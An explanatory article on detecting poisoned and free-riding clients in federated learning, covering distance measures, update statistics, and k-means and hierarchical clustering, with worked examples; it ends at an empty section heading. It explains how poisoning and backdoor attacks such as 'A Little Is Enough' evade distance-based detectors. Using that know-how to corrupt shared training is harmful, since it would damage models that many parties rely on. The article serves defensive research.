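# Clustering client updates to find suspicious participants in federated learning, and testing whether two clusters exist

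## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the reason to sort clients into groups

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients. Clients may be phones, or organisations such as hospitals and banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the result. A central server then combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, which hold typed messages and photos that are good training material but too private to collect.

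The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check what they did with it. A client can return an update that damages the model, plants hidden behaviour in it, or reflects no training at all. One family of defences computes a few statistics from each client's update, sorts the clients into groups and treats one group as suspicious. However, this sorting produces groups even when no client is misbehaving.

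### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the current model $w_t$, which for this purpose is a long list of numbers. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples. It adjusts the model in small steps that reduce the error on those examples, arrives at its own version $w^k_{t+1}$, and returns it. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

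$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

The difference $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ is the client's update, the change it proposes to the shared model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, each typically involving 50 to 5,000 devices. Federations of organisations ("cross-silo" learning) usually have between 2 and 100 clients, most of which take part in every round.

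The sizes $n_k$ are the clients' own claims, and a client that exaggerates gets more weight. For that reason Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, a defence against hidden behaviour, weight all clients equally, and so does Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*. With $m$ clients in the round the rule becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k$$

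Giving every client equal weight stops a client from gaining influence by lying about how much data it has, but one client can still control the average. Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. If the fifth sends −9, the average of all five is (4 − 9)/5 = −1, and the model moves as far in the wrong direction as it should have moved in the right one. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves the general case. However many honest clients there are, a single attacker can make the average equal any vector $U$ by sending $mU$ minus the sum of the other clients' vectors, where $m$ is the total number of clients.

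To reach $U$ exactly, an attacker must know the other updates, as Blanchard and colleagues assume. An attacker who only wants to do damage needs to know much less. An update of −9 among values near 1 is easy to spot, so a more careful attacker might send 0.5, which pulls the average down only to 0.9. This attacker needs more clients or more rounds, but is much harder to tell from an honest client with unusual data.

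### What the server is looking for

Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse overall or to stop training from converging. The attacker may corrupt the training data on the clients it controls, for instance by swapping labels, or may write their updates directly. In one subtle attack, called "A Little Is Enough", the malicious clients pool their updates, compute the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, and send the mean plus a small multiple of the standard deviation. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) tests its defence against this attack.

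A backdoor is a narrower attack, in which the model behaves normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen, where it gives the attacker's answer. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right, which would barely change its overall accuracy. They also cite an experiment in which an attacker who controlled 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors.

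Free-riders want the finished model but skip the training and send something that resembles an update. Nakamura describes several ways to fake one, from random numbers to the difference between the last two global models, which every client has already received. Free-riders who send that difference unaltered all send identical updates, so a more sophisticated version adds noise. Nakamura's main concern is the client that trains honestly for a few rounds and then stops. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), places free-riding among the threats that hurt the model's performance, but a free-rider, unlike a poisoner, needs the shared model to turn out well.

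### Honest clients with unusual data

Detecting poisoned updates would be fairly easy if honest clients all sent similar ones. They nearly would if their data were independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every client's examples come from the same distribution. In practice the data are non-IID. Avent and colleagues list several ways in which clients can differ: in their inputs (people slant their handwriting differently), in how common each label is (photos of kangaroos come mostly from Australia), in what a label looks like (parked cars may be covered in snow), in which label they would give the same input, and in how much data they have. An honest client whose photos show only two kinds of object will push the model towards those two, so its update may point well away from the others.

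Researchers usually have to simulate this by cutting up a standard dataset. The recipe of Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and gives each of 100 clients 500 training images. The class mix $q$ of each client is a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of shares that add up to one:

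$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha\, p)$$

Here $p$ is the overall class mix (10% each) and $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. When $\alpha$ is very large, every client has close to 10% of each class. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the clients' class mixes diverge until each client holds a single class. Even without an attacker, plain federated averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed settings, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all the data in one place.

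The same value of $\alpha$ can mean different things in different papers. Hsu and colleagues spread $\alpha$ over all $K$ classes, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses the other common convention, $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, which gives each class the full $\alpha$. With ten classes, $\alpha = 0.5$ in that convention equals $\alpha = 5$ in the Hsu convention. The share of a client's data in any one class then varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 24 for $\alpha = 0.5$ in the Hsu convention. Two experiments that both report 0.5 can therefore differ considerably in how difficult detection is. Raj P V and colleagues add that most studies test only one non-IID setting, although the same defence can behave very differently from one partition to the next.

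### Distances, majorities and error rates

To say that one update is unusual, the server needs a measure of how far apart two updates are. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{l} (\Delta_{i,l} - \Delta_{j,l})^2}$$

Cosine distance ignores length and compares direction only:

$$1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

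Cosine distance is 0 for updates that point the same way, 1 for updates at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The updates (3, 4) and (30, 40) are 45 apart in Euclidean distance and 0 apart in cosine distance. The updates (3, 4) and (4, −3) have the same length and are only about 7 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine distance is 1. So an attacker who multiplies an update by ten to give it more influence is easy to spot by Euclidean distance but not by cosine distance. Nguyen and colleagues describe backdoored models that are unusual in direction, others that are unusual in length, and others that an attacker has trained to be unusual in neither.

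Whether the server compares updates or whole models also matters if it uses cosine distance. Subtracting the same $w_t$ from every client's model changes the angles between the vectors but not the Euclidean distances.

The server cannot tell from distances alone which group of clients is honest. Most defences therefore assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the clients in a round are malicious. Nakamura justifies this for free-riders, who would be unlikely to get a good model if most clients were faking. For poisoners it is only an assumption. Some methods need more than a bare majority. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues propose in place of averaging, selects the update closest to its neighbours and requires $2f + 2 < n$ for $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, so it tolerates at most three attackers among ten clients.

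The assumption has to hold in each round, and it can fail by chance when the server samples clients at random. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients per round, at least half of them will be malicious in about 15% of rounds. With a hundred clients per round, this almost never happens.

Three rates describe how well a detector does:

- The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags as malicious.
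- Recall is the share of malicious clients that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged clients that are in fact malicious.

In a round with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, suppose the detector flags 8 of the malicious clients and 9 honest ones. Recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%, but precision is only 47% (8/17), so more than half of the excluded clients are honest. Some papers, such as the one by Mármol Campos and colleagues, instead report a single accuracy figure, the proportion of clients classified correctly. In this round, a detector that never flagged anyone would have 90% accuracy.

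When nobody is attacking, recall is undefined and any flag makes precision zero, so the false positive rate is the most useful measure. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha and Cordeiro, 2026) reports false positive rates of 31–32% under strongly non-IID data for the closest rival that stopped backdoors about as well as the paper's method, which stayed below 10%.

### Five decisions

A server that sorts clients into groups must decide what to measure about each client, how to cluster the measurements, whether the resulting split is real, which group is suspicious, and what to do with that group.

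The FLAegis defence of Mármol Campos and colleagues combines all five in one system. The server converts each client's model weights into a string of symbols, using one symbol for each of 45 bands of values, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of clients. A clustering algorithm then chooses the number of groups. If it finds only one, the server keeps every client. Otherwise, the server divides the clients again into exactly two groups, labels the smaller one malicious and leaves it out of the round. It then combines the remaining updates with an averaging rule that resists outliers, in case the clustering missed an attacker.

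Clustering client updates requires the server to read each one, so it does not work in its plain form under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) let the server read every update and note that sorting and clustering take a lot of computation on protected values. Group testing, which examines sums over groups of clients, is a partial workaround.

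Testing whether the split is real is the easiest step to skip, because an algorithm told to find two groups finds two in every round. If nine honest clients have statistics spaced evenly from 0.81 to 0.89, there is no gap in the values, but the tightest two-way split still puts four clients on one side and five on the other. A server that always discards the smaller group would throw out four of the nine, a false positive rate of 44% with no attacker present. Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection to earlier defences that always split the clients in two, and they look for a single dense majority instead. During an attack, the smaller group can also be the wrong one to discard, so *STAR-FL* (2026) examines each cluster further before labelling it.

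If the same clients have unusual data in every round, a careless split will tend to remove them every time, and the shared model will learn little from them. Avent and colleagues warn that a federation may have a long tail of such users, whose updates a server can mistake for noise. Letting the algorithm choose the number of groups, as FLAegis does, doesn't solve this problem. Mármol Campos and colleagues take a second cluster as a sign of malicious clients, but two hospitals with very different patients could also produce one.

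## Choosing what to measure about each client

Whether two hospitals with very different patients end up in separate clusters depends largely on what the server measures. If the server clusters the updates themselves, each client is a point with as many coordinates as the model has parameters. Even modest image classifiers have millions of parameters, and with so many coordinates the distances between clients carry little information.

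### Why raw updates cluster badly

Random points in a high-dimensional space all lie at nearly the same distance from one another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, build their defence on this fact. They cite a theorem about the distances $D$ of random points from an origin. If the spread of these distances shrinks relative to their average as the number of dimensions grows, then the farthest point is hardly farther away than the nearest:

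$$\frac{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}{D_{\min}} \to 0$$

The condition holds, for example, when the coordinates vary independently.

Training noise makes this worse. Clients train on small random batches, so even two honest clients with the same kind of data return somewhat different updates. Suppose a model has one million parameters and this noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in each. Two honest updates are then about 1.414 apart. If an attacker trains the same way but shifts 25 chosen parameters by 0.01, ten times the noise, the shift is obvious in any one of those parameters. But over the whole update, the attacker's distance from an honest client rises only to 1.415, an increase of 0.06%, while the distances between honest pairs vary by about 0.07% through chance alone.

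An attacker can also change every parameter and still hide. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, write the entries of an "A Little Is Enough" update as $\mu_j - z\,\sigma_j$, where $\mu_j$ is the mean of parameter $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation. With $z = 0.3$, the attackers lie less than a third as far from the average update as a typical honest client, so a distance-based rule will tend to prefer them. The attack still does damage because the standard deviation is larger than the mean in many parameters. For example, if $\mu_j = 0.01$ and $\sigma_j = 0.05$, the attacker sends −0.005 and pushes the parameter the wrong way. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with 10 malicious clients out of 50, the attack reduced accuracy under Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates,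 from 93.1% to 42.6%.

Real updates are easier to separate than random points, because their coordinates do not vary independently. A client with many cat photos moves thousands of parameters together, so much of the difference between clients lies along a few directions. A good statistic picks out such directions or averages the noise away. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) replaces each update with a much shorter vector before comparing clients, drawing on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma about random projections. For 100 clients, the lemma guarantees that about 4,000 random combinations of the parameters keep every squared distance within 10% of its original value, however large the model is. This saves a great deal of computation, but an attacker who was hard to detect from the original distances is just as hard to detect from the projected ones.

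### Direction and length

The most common statistic is the cosine distance between every pair of clients, which gives a square table with one row per client. These distances reveal updates that point the wrong way, and also free-riders who send identical copies, since the distance between identical copies is zero. Noise also makes the distances harder to tell apart. If each honest update consists of a common part plus independent noise three times as long, two honest clients have a cosine similarity of only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, or a distance of 0.9. A client that reverses the sign of its whole update is then at distance 1.1 from the others. This gap is usable but narrow, and an honest client whose photos show only two kinds of object can easily fall between the two values.

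Cosine distance ignores scaling, so many defences also measure the length of the update, $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert$. Xu and colleagues' SignGuard divides each length by the median length in the round and rejects clients whose ratio is below 0.1 or above 3. The upper limit is stricter because a very short update does little harm. This check stops an attacker who multiplies an update by a hundred, but not one who shrinks the update to an ordinary length. Honest clients with a lot of data may also look suspicious, because they take more training steps and can move further from the starting model.

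Huang and colleagues use both numbers and add a third, the Manhattan distance $\sum_j |\Delta_{i,j}|$, which sums the absolute changes. They argue that it works better in high dimensions because the gap between its largest and smallest values grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, while the Euclidean gap stays constant. However, the typical Manhattan distance also grows faster than the typical Euclidean distance, and relative to the typical distance, both gaps shrink at the same rate. The wider gap is therefore not evidence that Manhattan distance separates clients better.

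A simpler reason to use both Euclidean and Manhattan length is that together they show whether a client has changed many parameters slightly or a few parameters a lot, which neither can show alone. For example, the changes (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have Euclidean length 2, but their Manhattan lengths are 4 and 2.

The experiments support combining the three measures. When attackers only scaled up their updates, any one measure kept the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to about 2% or less. Huang and colleagues then tested attackers who train on rare inputs that honest clients seldom have and who keep their updates to an ordinary length. With any one measure alone, this attack succeeded 54% to 67% of the time, about the same as with no defence. Using cosine and Manhattan distance together reduced the rate to 6.6%, and using all three measures reduced it to 3.1%.

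The way the server compares two clients' values can matter as much as the values. *MARS* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form sorts both lists of numbers and averages the differences between entries of the same rank. The lists (5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) are 7.1 apart in Euclidean distance and 0 apart in Wasserstein distance. Ignoring the order of the entries helps if two attackers plant the same backdoor in different parts of the network. In a test on CIFAR-10 against a backdoor attack called CerP, MARS detected every malicious client and flagged no honest ones. With Euclidean or cosine distance instead, it detected only about a third of the attackers and flagged more than half of the honest clients.

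### Signs and ranks

SignGuard's main features are the shares of positive, negative and zero entries in each update. The server computes them on a random 10% of the parameters, clusters the updates and keeps the largest cluster. These shares reveal the "A Little Is Enough" attack because subtracting $0.3\sigma_j$ from every coordinate turns many small positive values negative. A malicious update therefore has an unusual mix of signs even when it is close to the average in distance. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, SignGuard kept 95% of honest updates under this attack and none of the malicious ones.

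The same features are almost useless against a client that reverses its update. Reversal swaps the positive and negative shares, which were already about equal in the ResNet-18 network that Xu and colleagues trained. SignGuard kept 39% of the sign-flipped updates and threw out 31% of the honest ones. When the features also included each update's cosine similarity to an estimate of the correct update, SignGuard kept 10% of the sign-flipped updates. That version also threw out more than a fifth of honest updates under every attack in the comparison, although all clients had the same kind of data.

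The length check and the sign features cover different attacks. In another test by Xu and colleagues, against clients that reversed and enlarged their updates, the model reached 25% accuracy with clustering alone (including the similarity feature), 44% with the length check alone, and 92% with both.

*Detecting Poisoning Nodes in Federated Learning by Ranking Gradients* also discards the size of the values but keeps their order. The server ranks the clients from lowest to highest on each parameter, then records the mean and standard deviation of each client's ranks across all parameters. With 50 clients and independent noise, an honest client's rank varies over the whole range, with a standard deviation of about 14. A client that always sends the mean minus 0.3 standard deviations stays near the 38th percentile in every parameter, so its average rank is ordinary but its ranks barely vary.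 An honest client with unusual data tends to have ranks that vary more than normal, because it is near the top or bottom unusually often.

### The output layer and principal components

Instead of summarising the whole update, the server can look at one part of it. The output layer of a classifier turns internal features into a score for each class. In ResNet-18 with ten classes it has 5,130 of about 11 million parameters, and its update is closely tied to the client's labels. For one training example with features $h$ and predicted probabilities $p$, the gradient of the usual loss for the weights of class $c$ is

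$$(p_c - \mathbf{1}[y = c])\,h$$

where the bracket equals 1 if $c$ is the correct label and 0 otherwise. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so every example raises the score of its own class and lowers all the others. A client that relabels dogs as horses pushes the horse weights towards dog-like features, which honest clients do not do. But an honest client with no dogs also lowers the dog scores in every training step, and from the output layer alone it can look much like the attacker.

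*STAR-FL* uses only the output layer, because this saves computation and backdoor attacks mostly change that layer. In *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues keep all the parameters but multiply the output layer's by 1.5 before computing cosine distances. This is safer against attackers who know the defence, since they could send a normal-looking output layer and hide the backdoor in earlier layers.

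Skewed labels seem to hurt STAR-FL. With 30% of clients malicious on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the attack success rate was 3.6% when all clients had the same class mix, 9.1% with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, and 20.1% with 0.5. These figures are for the whole system, which also compares clients with their own past and adjusts the learning rate. Each of those components worked well alone when only 10% of clients were attackers, so it is hard to tell how much the output layer contributes.

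STAR-FL then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each client's output layer to two numbers. The server subtracts the average update, finds the direction along which the clients differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and records each client's position along both. Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply PCA to the model parameters in their backdoor defence, CLIP-Fed, because they consider distances more reliable in fewer dimensions. *EnCAgg* (2026) also reduces updates to two dimensions, and sets its clustering radius using a few clients known to be honest.

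PCA removes much of the noise, but it keeps the directions with the most variation, whatever the cause. If a fifth of the clients share a malicious shift of size $s$, the shift contributes a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × $s^2$ = 0.16$s^2$. Suppose honest clients also differ along two directions because of their class mix, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The malicious shift then appears in a two-dimensional projection only if $s$ is greater than about 2.5. If the shift is smaller, the server instead sees a split between honest clients with different data. A very large malicious shift takes up the first component almost alone, which leaves only one dimension to show how the other clients differ.

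### Low-frequency coefficients

FreqFed, the defence of Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023), in *FreqFed*, treats a matrix of model weights as if it were an image and applies the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool of image compression. For an $M \times N$ matrix $x$ the coefficients are

$$X(k,l) = c_k c_l \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\cos\!\left(\frac{k\pi(2m+1)}{2M}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{l\pi(2n+1)}{2N}\right)$$

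with constants $c_k$ and $c_l$ that keep the overall scale the same. When $k$ and $l$ are small, the cosines change slowly across the matrix, so the coefficient is a weighted sum over large blocks of weights. FreqFed keeps only these low-frequency coefficients, about an eighth of the total for a large square matrix, and computes the cosine distance between clients on them.

The transform preserves all distances and angles, so any benefit must come from dropping the other seven-eighths of the coefficients. Fereidooni and colleagues justify dropping them by citing earlier findings that most of the energy in network weights lies at low frequencies and that networks learn low-frequency patterns first. It is less clear why a backdoor should show up at low frequencies, since the order of neurons in most layers is arbitrary and neighbouring weights need not have anything in common.

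When 49% of clients maliciously flipped labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77.1% with FreqFed and 65.4% with FLAME, compared with 77.3% without an attack. Against an ordinary backdoor from a quarter of the clients, both defences cut the attack success rate to zero, so FreqFed's advantage appears mainly in attacks on overall accuracy. Fereidooni and colleagues also tested attackers who added a penalty during training to keep their low-frequency coefficients close to those of honest models, and FreqFed still removed them. It can fail once attackers make up half of the clients, because it keeps the largest cluster.

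These tests measure how well the shared model performs, but not how many honest clients the server excluded. The model can perform well even when that number is high. For example, the version of SignGuard that dropped more than a fifth of honest updates still produced a model within about a percentage point of normal accuracy under most attacks.

### One round or many

Each of these statistics can be computed from one round or from several. Suppose a malicious client adds the same shift $s$ in every round, and the noise is independent from round to round with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $T$ rounds, the total shift is $Ts$, while the standard deviation of the total noise is only $\sqrt{T}\sigma$. If $s = \sigma$, the total shift after 25 rounds is five times the standard deviation of the total noise.

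MUD-HoG, which Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, designed for a mixture of attackers, uses two histories for each client $i$ at round $\tau$:

$$h_i^{\text{short}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=\tau-3}^{\tau-1}\Delta_{t,i}, \qquad h_i^{\text{long}} = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1}\Delta_{t,i}$$

The server first removes the sign-flippers, which are the clients whose short history has a negative cosine similarity to the median client's. It then clusters the remaining short histories to find clients that add random noise. Finally, it divides the long histories into two groups and treats the smaller one as clients that flip labels, whose small but steady push becomes visible only in the sum. In a test with 40 clients, 27.5% of them malicious, the server identified sign-flippers and noise-adders in round 4, the earliest round in which it could decide, and label-flippers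 by round 6.

Gupta and colleagues assume that attackers attack in every round, the case that suits accumulation best. A client might instead train honestly for 40 rounds and then add a shift of $s = \sigma$ in each of the next five. Its total shift is $5\sigma$ against accumulated noise of $\sqrt{45}\sigma \approx 6.7\sigma$, so the attack is less visible in the long sum (0.75 times the noise) than in the latest round alone (1.0) or a three-round average (1.7). In practice the long sum reacts even more slowly, because honest updates tend to shrink during training, as Yuan and colleagues note, so the large early updates dominate it.

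Accumulation also strengthens the signal of an honest client with unusual data. Its label mix is the same in every round, so its difference from the others grows just as a steady attacker's does. Gupta and colleagues address a related case, which they call unreliable clients. In their experiments, these clients train on less data, and half of their images are blurred. Their short histories end up near those of the noise-adding attackers, so the server looks for the largest gap in the two groups' distances from the median client and gives the closer clients half weight instead of excluding them.

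Comparing a client with its own past avoids some of this trouble, because a hospital with unusual patients sends consistently unusual updates. STAR-FL, tested against attackers who poison only every third round, measures the cosine similarity between a client's update and a moving average of its updates. *KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) compares each update with the client's previous one, and removes all trust in the client at once if the two point more than 90 degrees apart. FLDetector predicts each update from the client's history and scores the error. This approach has the opposite weakness to MUD-HoG, because a client that flips its signs in every round is consistent with its past, and KeTS needs an extension to catch it.

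A server can only use a client's history if it recognises that client from one round to the next. Xu and colleagues assume the server cannot recognise clients, because updates may arrive anonymously. In a federation of phones, the same device may return only rarely, so histories suit a small group of organisations much better.

### Putting statistics on one scale

A server that uses several statistics has to combine them. In one round, lengths might run from 5 to 50, cosine distances from 0 to 2 and shares of positive signs from 0.45 to 0.55. If the server clusters these numbers without rescaling them, length almost entirely determines the clusters. The penalty in KeTS has the same problem because it adds one minus the cosine similarity, which is at most 1 in that method, to a Euclidean distance that has no upper limit.

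The usual remedy is to subtract the mean of each statistic and divide by its standard deviation, but the attackers' values affect both. Suppose ten clients send updates with lengths 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 10, and only the last is malicious. The mean is 1.9, which is larger than every honest value, and the standard deviation is 2.7. The attacker's score is (10 − 1.9)/2.7 = 3.0. A length of 1,000 would also score about 3.0, because no score among ten values can exceed $\sqrt{10-1} = 3$. With ten clients, a server that flags only those more than three standard deviations from the mean will therefore never flag anyone.

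The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) avoid this:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \operatorname{med}(x)}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{MAD}(x)}, \qquad \operatorname{MAD}(x) = \operatorname{med}_j\,\lvert x_j - \operatorname{med}(x)\rvert$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. In the example the median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, so the attacker scores 9/0.148 ≈ 61 and the honest client at 1.2 scores 1.3. If the ninth client is also malicious and sends a length of 2.0, the ordinary method gives it a score of 0.01, the lowest in the round, because the large attacker raises the mean to 1.98. With the median and MAD it scores 6.7.

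Standardising with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) still depends on an honest majority, and works less well as attackers approach half of the clients. If 40% of clients are malicious and all have higher values than the honest ones, the median falls at about the 83rd percentile of the honest values. The MAD is also zero whenever more than half of the clients share the same value, so the server needs a minimum for the denominator. Standardising gives every statistic equal weight, including useless ones, which add noise to the clustering.

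Two statistics that measure nearly the same thing also count twice. Huang and colleagues correct for this by whitening, which uses the covariance matrix to take account of how the statistics vary together. For each measure they add up a client's differences from all the others, collect the three totals in a vector $x'_i$, and compute

$$\delta_i = \sqrt{x_i'^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,x'_i}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of these vectors in the current round. Against the attack with rare inputs, whitening cut the success rate to 3.1%, compared with 62.2% when they only divided each measure by its maximum. But $\Sigma$ is the ordinary covariance matrix, so a few extreme attackers can inflate it just as they inflate a standard deviation.

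Every statistic in the table below also singles out some honest clients. The last column follows mostly from how the statistics are calculated, but Gupta and colleagues tested the case of blurred images directly.

| Statistic | Misconduct it reveals | Honest client it may confuse with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise cosine distance | Reversed updates, identical free-riders | Has only a few classes |
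| Length of the update | Scaled-up updates | Has far more data and trains for more steps |
| Shares of signs | "A Little Is Enough" | Leaves many parameters unchanged |
| Mean and spread of ranks | Updates that keep to one rank | Has extreme values in many parameters |
| Output layer | Flipped labels, many backdoors | Lacks a class that most others have |
| First two principal components | A large shift common to several attackers | Belongs to a small group with similar data |
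| Low-frequency coefficients | Flipped labels, backdoors | Has a rare kind of data |
| Average of the last three rounds | Reversed or noisy updates | Has blurred images or little data |
| Sum over all rounds | Steady label-flipping | Has the same unusual data in every round |
| Change from the client's own past | Attacks in some rounds only | Has just started collecting different data |

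## Splitting clients in two with k-means and hierarchical clustering

Once each client has comparable statistics, the server can divide the clients into two groups and treat one group as suspicious. Most such defences use k-means, which moves two centre points until each is at the middle of its group, or hierarchical clustering, which starts with every client alone and merges them step by step.

Three small invented rounds show what these algorithms do with and without an attacker. Each round has ten clients, each with a single anomaly score that is higher when the client's update looks more unusual.

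- Round A has two attackers, with the highest scores: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 12, 13.
- Round B has no attacker but two kinds of honest data: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 8, 9, 9, 10.
- Round C has no attacker and no groups: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10.

### k-means with two groups

k-means looks for the two groups $G_1$ and $G_2$ that make the spread within the groups as small as possible. It measures this spread as the sum of squared distances from each client $x_i$ to the mean $\bar{x}_g$ of its group:

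$$W = \sum_{g=1}^{2}\ \sum_{i \in G_g} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_g \rVert^2$$

The server picks two starting centres, assigns each client to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its clients, and repeats until no client changes group. Suppose it starts badly in round A, with centres at 1 and 2. The halfway point is 1.5, so the first group holds only the client that scored 1. The new centres are 1 and 5.3, which moves the halfway point to 3.2. The next two steps move the centres to 2.7 and 10, then to 3 and 12.5. The halfway point is now 7.75, no client changes group, and the algorithm stops with the two attackers in their own group.

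From some starting points k-means stops at a worse split than the best one, so software usually runs it several times. With a single score per client, the server can simply sort the scores and try all nine possible cuts. The best cuts for the three rounds are:

| Round | Groups | Distance between centres | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 (eight clients), 12 to 13 (two) | 9.5 | 92% |
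| B | 1 to 4 (six clients), 8 to 10 (four) | 6.5 | 93% |
| C | 1 to 5 (five clients), 6 to 10 (five) | 5.0 | 76% |

By this measure, round B, which has no attacker, splits slightly better than round A. Splitting removes three-quarters of the spread even in round C, where the scores are evenly spaced. Cutting any evenly spaced values in half removes about that much.

k-means can also miss a real attacker, because a few distant points add less to $W$ than a large group does. Suppose 98 honest clients have normally distributed scores and two attackers share one higher score. The best two-way split isolates the attackers only if they are more than about 6.6 standard deviations above the honest average. If they are closer than that, k-means does better by cutting the honest clients in two and leaving the attackers in the upper part.

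### Merging clients step by step

Agglomerative clustering, the usual form of hierarchical clustering, begins with ten groups of one client each. It merges the two closest groups, then the next two, until a single group remains. Under Ward's rule, the closest groups are those whose merger adds least to the spread $W$. For groups $P$ and $Q$ with $n_P$ and $n_Q$ clients, the added spread is

$$\frac{n_P\, n_Q}{n_P + n_Q}\, \lVert \bar{x}_P - \bar{x}_Q \rVert^2$$

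In round A, joining the client at 1 to the pair at 2 costs $(1 \times 2)/3 \times 1^2 = 0.67$. The full sequence is:

| Merge | Groups joined | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | the pairs with equal scores (2 and 2, 3 and 3, 4 and 4) | 0 each |
| 4 | 12 and 13 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 and {2, 2} | 0.67 |
| 6 | {4, 4} and 5 | 0.67 |
| 7 | {1, 2, 2} and {3, 3} | 2.13 |
| 8 | {1, 2, 2, 3, 3} and {4, 4, 5} | 8.53 |
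| 9 | the eight lower clients and {12, 13} | 144.4 |

Software draws this sequence as a tree, or dendrogram, with each merge at a height equal to the increase it causes in the within-cluster sum of squares. (SciPy, a common Python library, uses the square root of twice that increase, so its last merge is at 17.0.) To get two groups, the server cuts the tree just below the top, which undoes the last merge and separates the attackers from everyone else. The jump from 8.5 to 144.4 suggests that the last merge joined two groups that do not belong together.

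Round B has a similar tree, with a last merge of 101.4 after one of 4.2, and the cut separates the two kinds of honest client. Round C has a last merge of 60 after one of 12. Many of its merges are tied, and depending on how the software breaks ties, the groups are clients 1 to 4 and 5 to 10, or 1 to 6 and 7 to 10. In the first case, a server that discards the smaller group would remove the four clients with the lowest anomaly scores.

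### Choosing a linkage rule

Ward's rule is one of several linkage rules, which define how far apart two groups are. The choice of rule matters most when one client lies far from the rest, or when a chain of intermediate clients connects two groups.

| Linkage | Distance between two groups | A lone outlier | A chain of intermediate clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Between their two closest members | Isolates it | Follows the chain and joins the groups at its ends |
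| Average | Mean over all pairs with one member in each group | Usually isolates it | Usually cuts the chain |
| Complete | Between their two farthest members | May add it to the nearest group | Cuts the chain into groups of similar width |
| Ward | Increase in spread if they merge | Often adds it to the nearest group | Cuts the chain into groups of similar size |

Suppose nine honest clients score 1 to 9 and a single attacker scores 12.5. Single and average linkage leave the attacker alone. Complete linkage and Ward's rule group the attacker with the higher-scoring honest clients and put the lower-scoring ones in the other group. In round C, the clients form one long chain. Single linkage joins all ten at a distance of 1, so any two-way split depends on how ties are broken. The other three rules cut the chain near the middle.

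Ward's rule needs group means and squared Euclidean distances, so a server that has only a table of cosine distances usually uses average linkage. The server can also rescale every update to length one and use Ward's rule, because the squared Euclidean distance between two such updates is twice their cosine distance.

### Auror's distance cut-off

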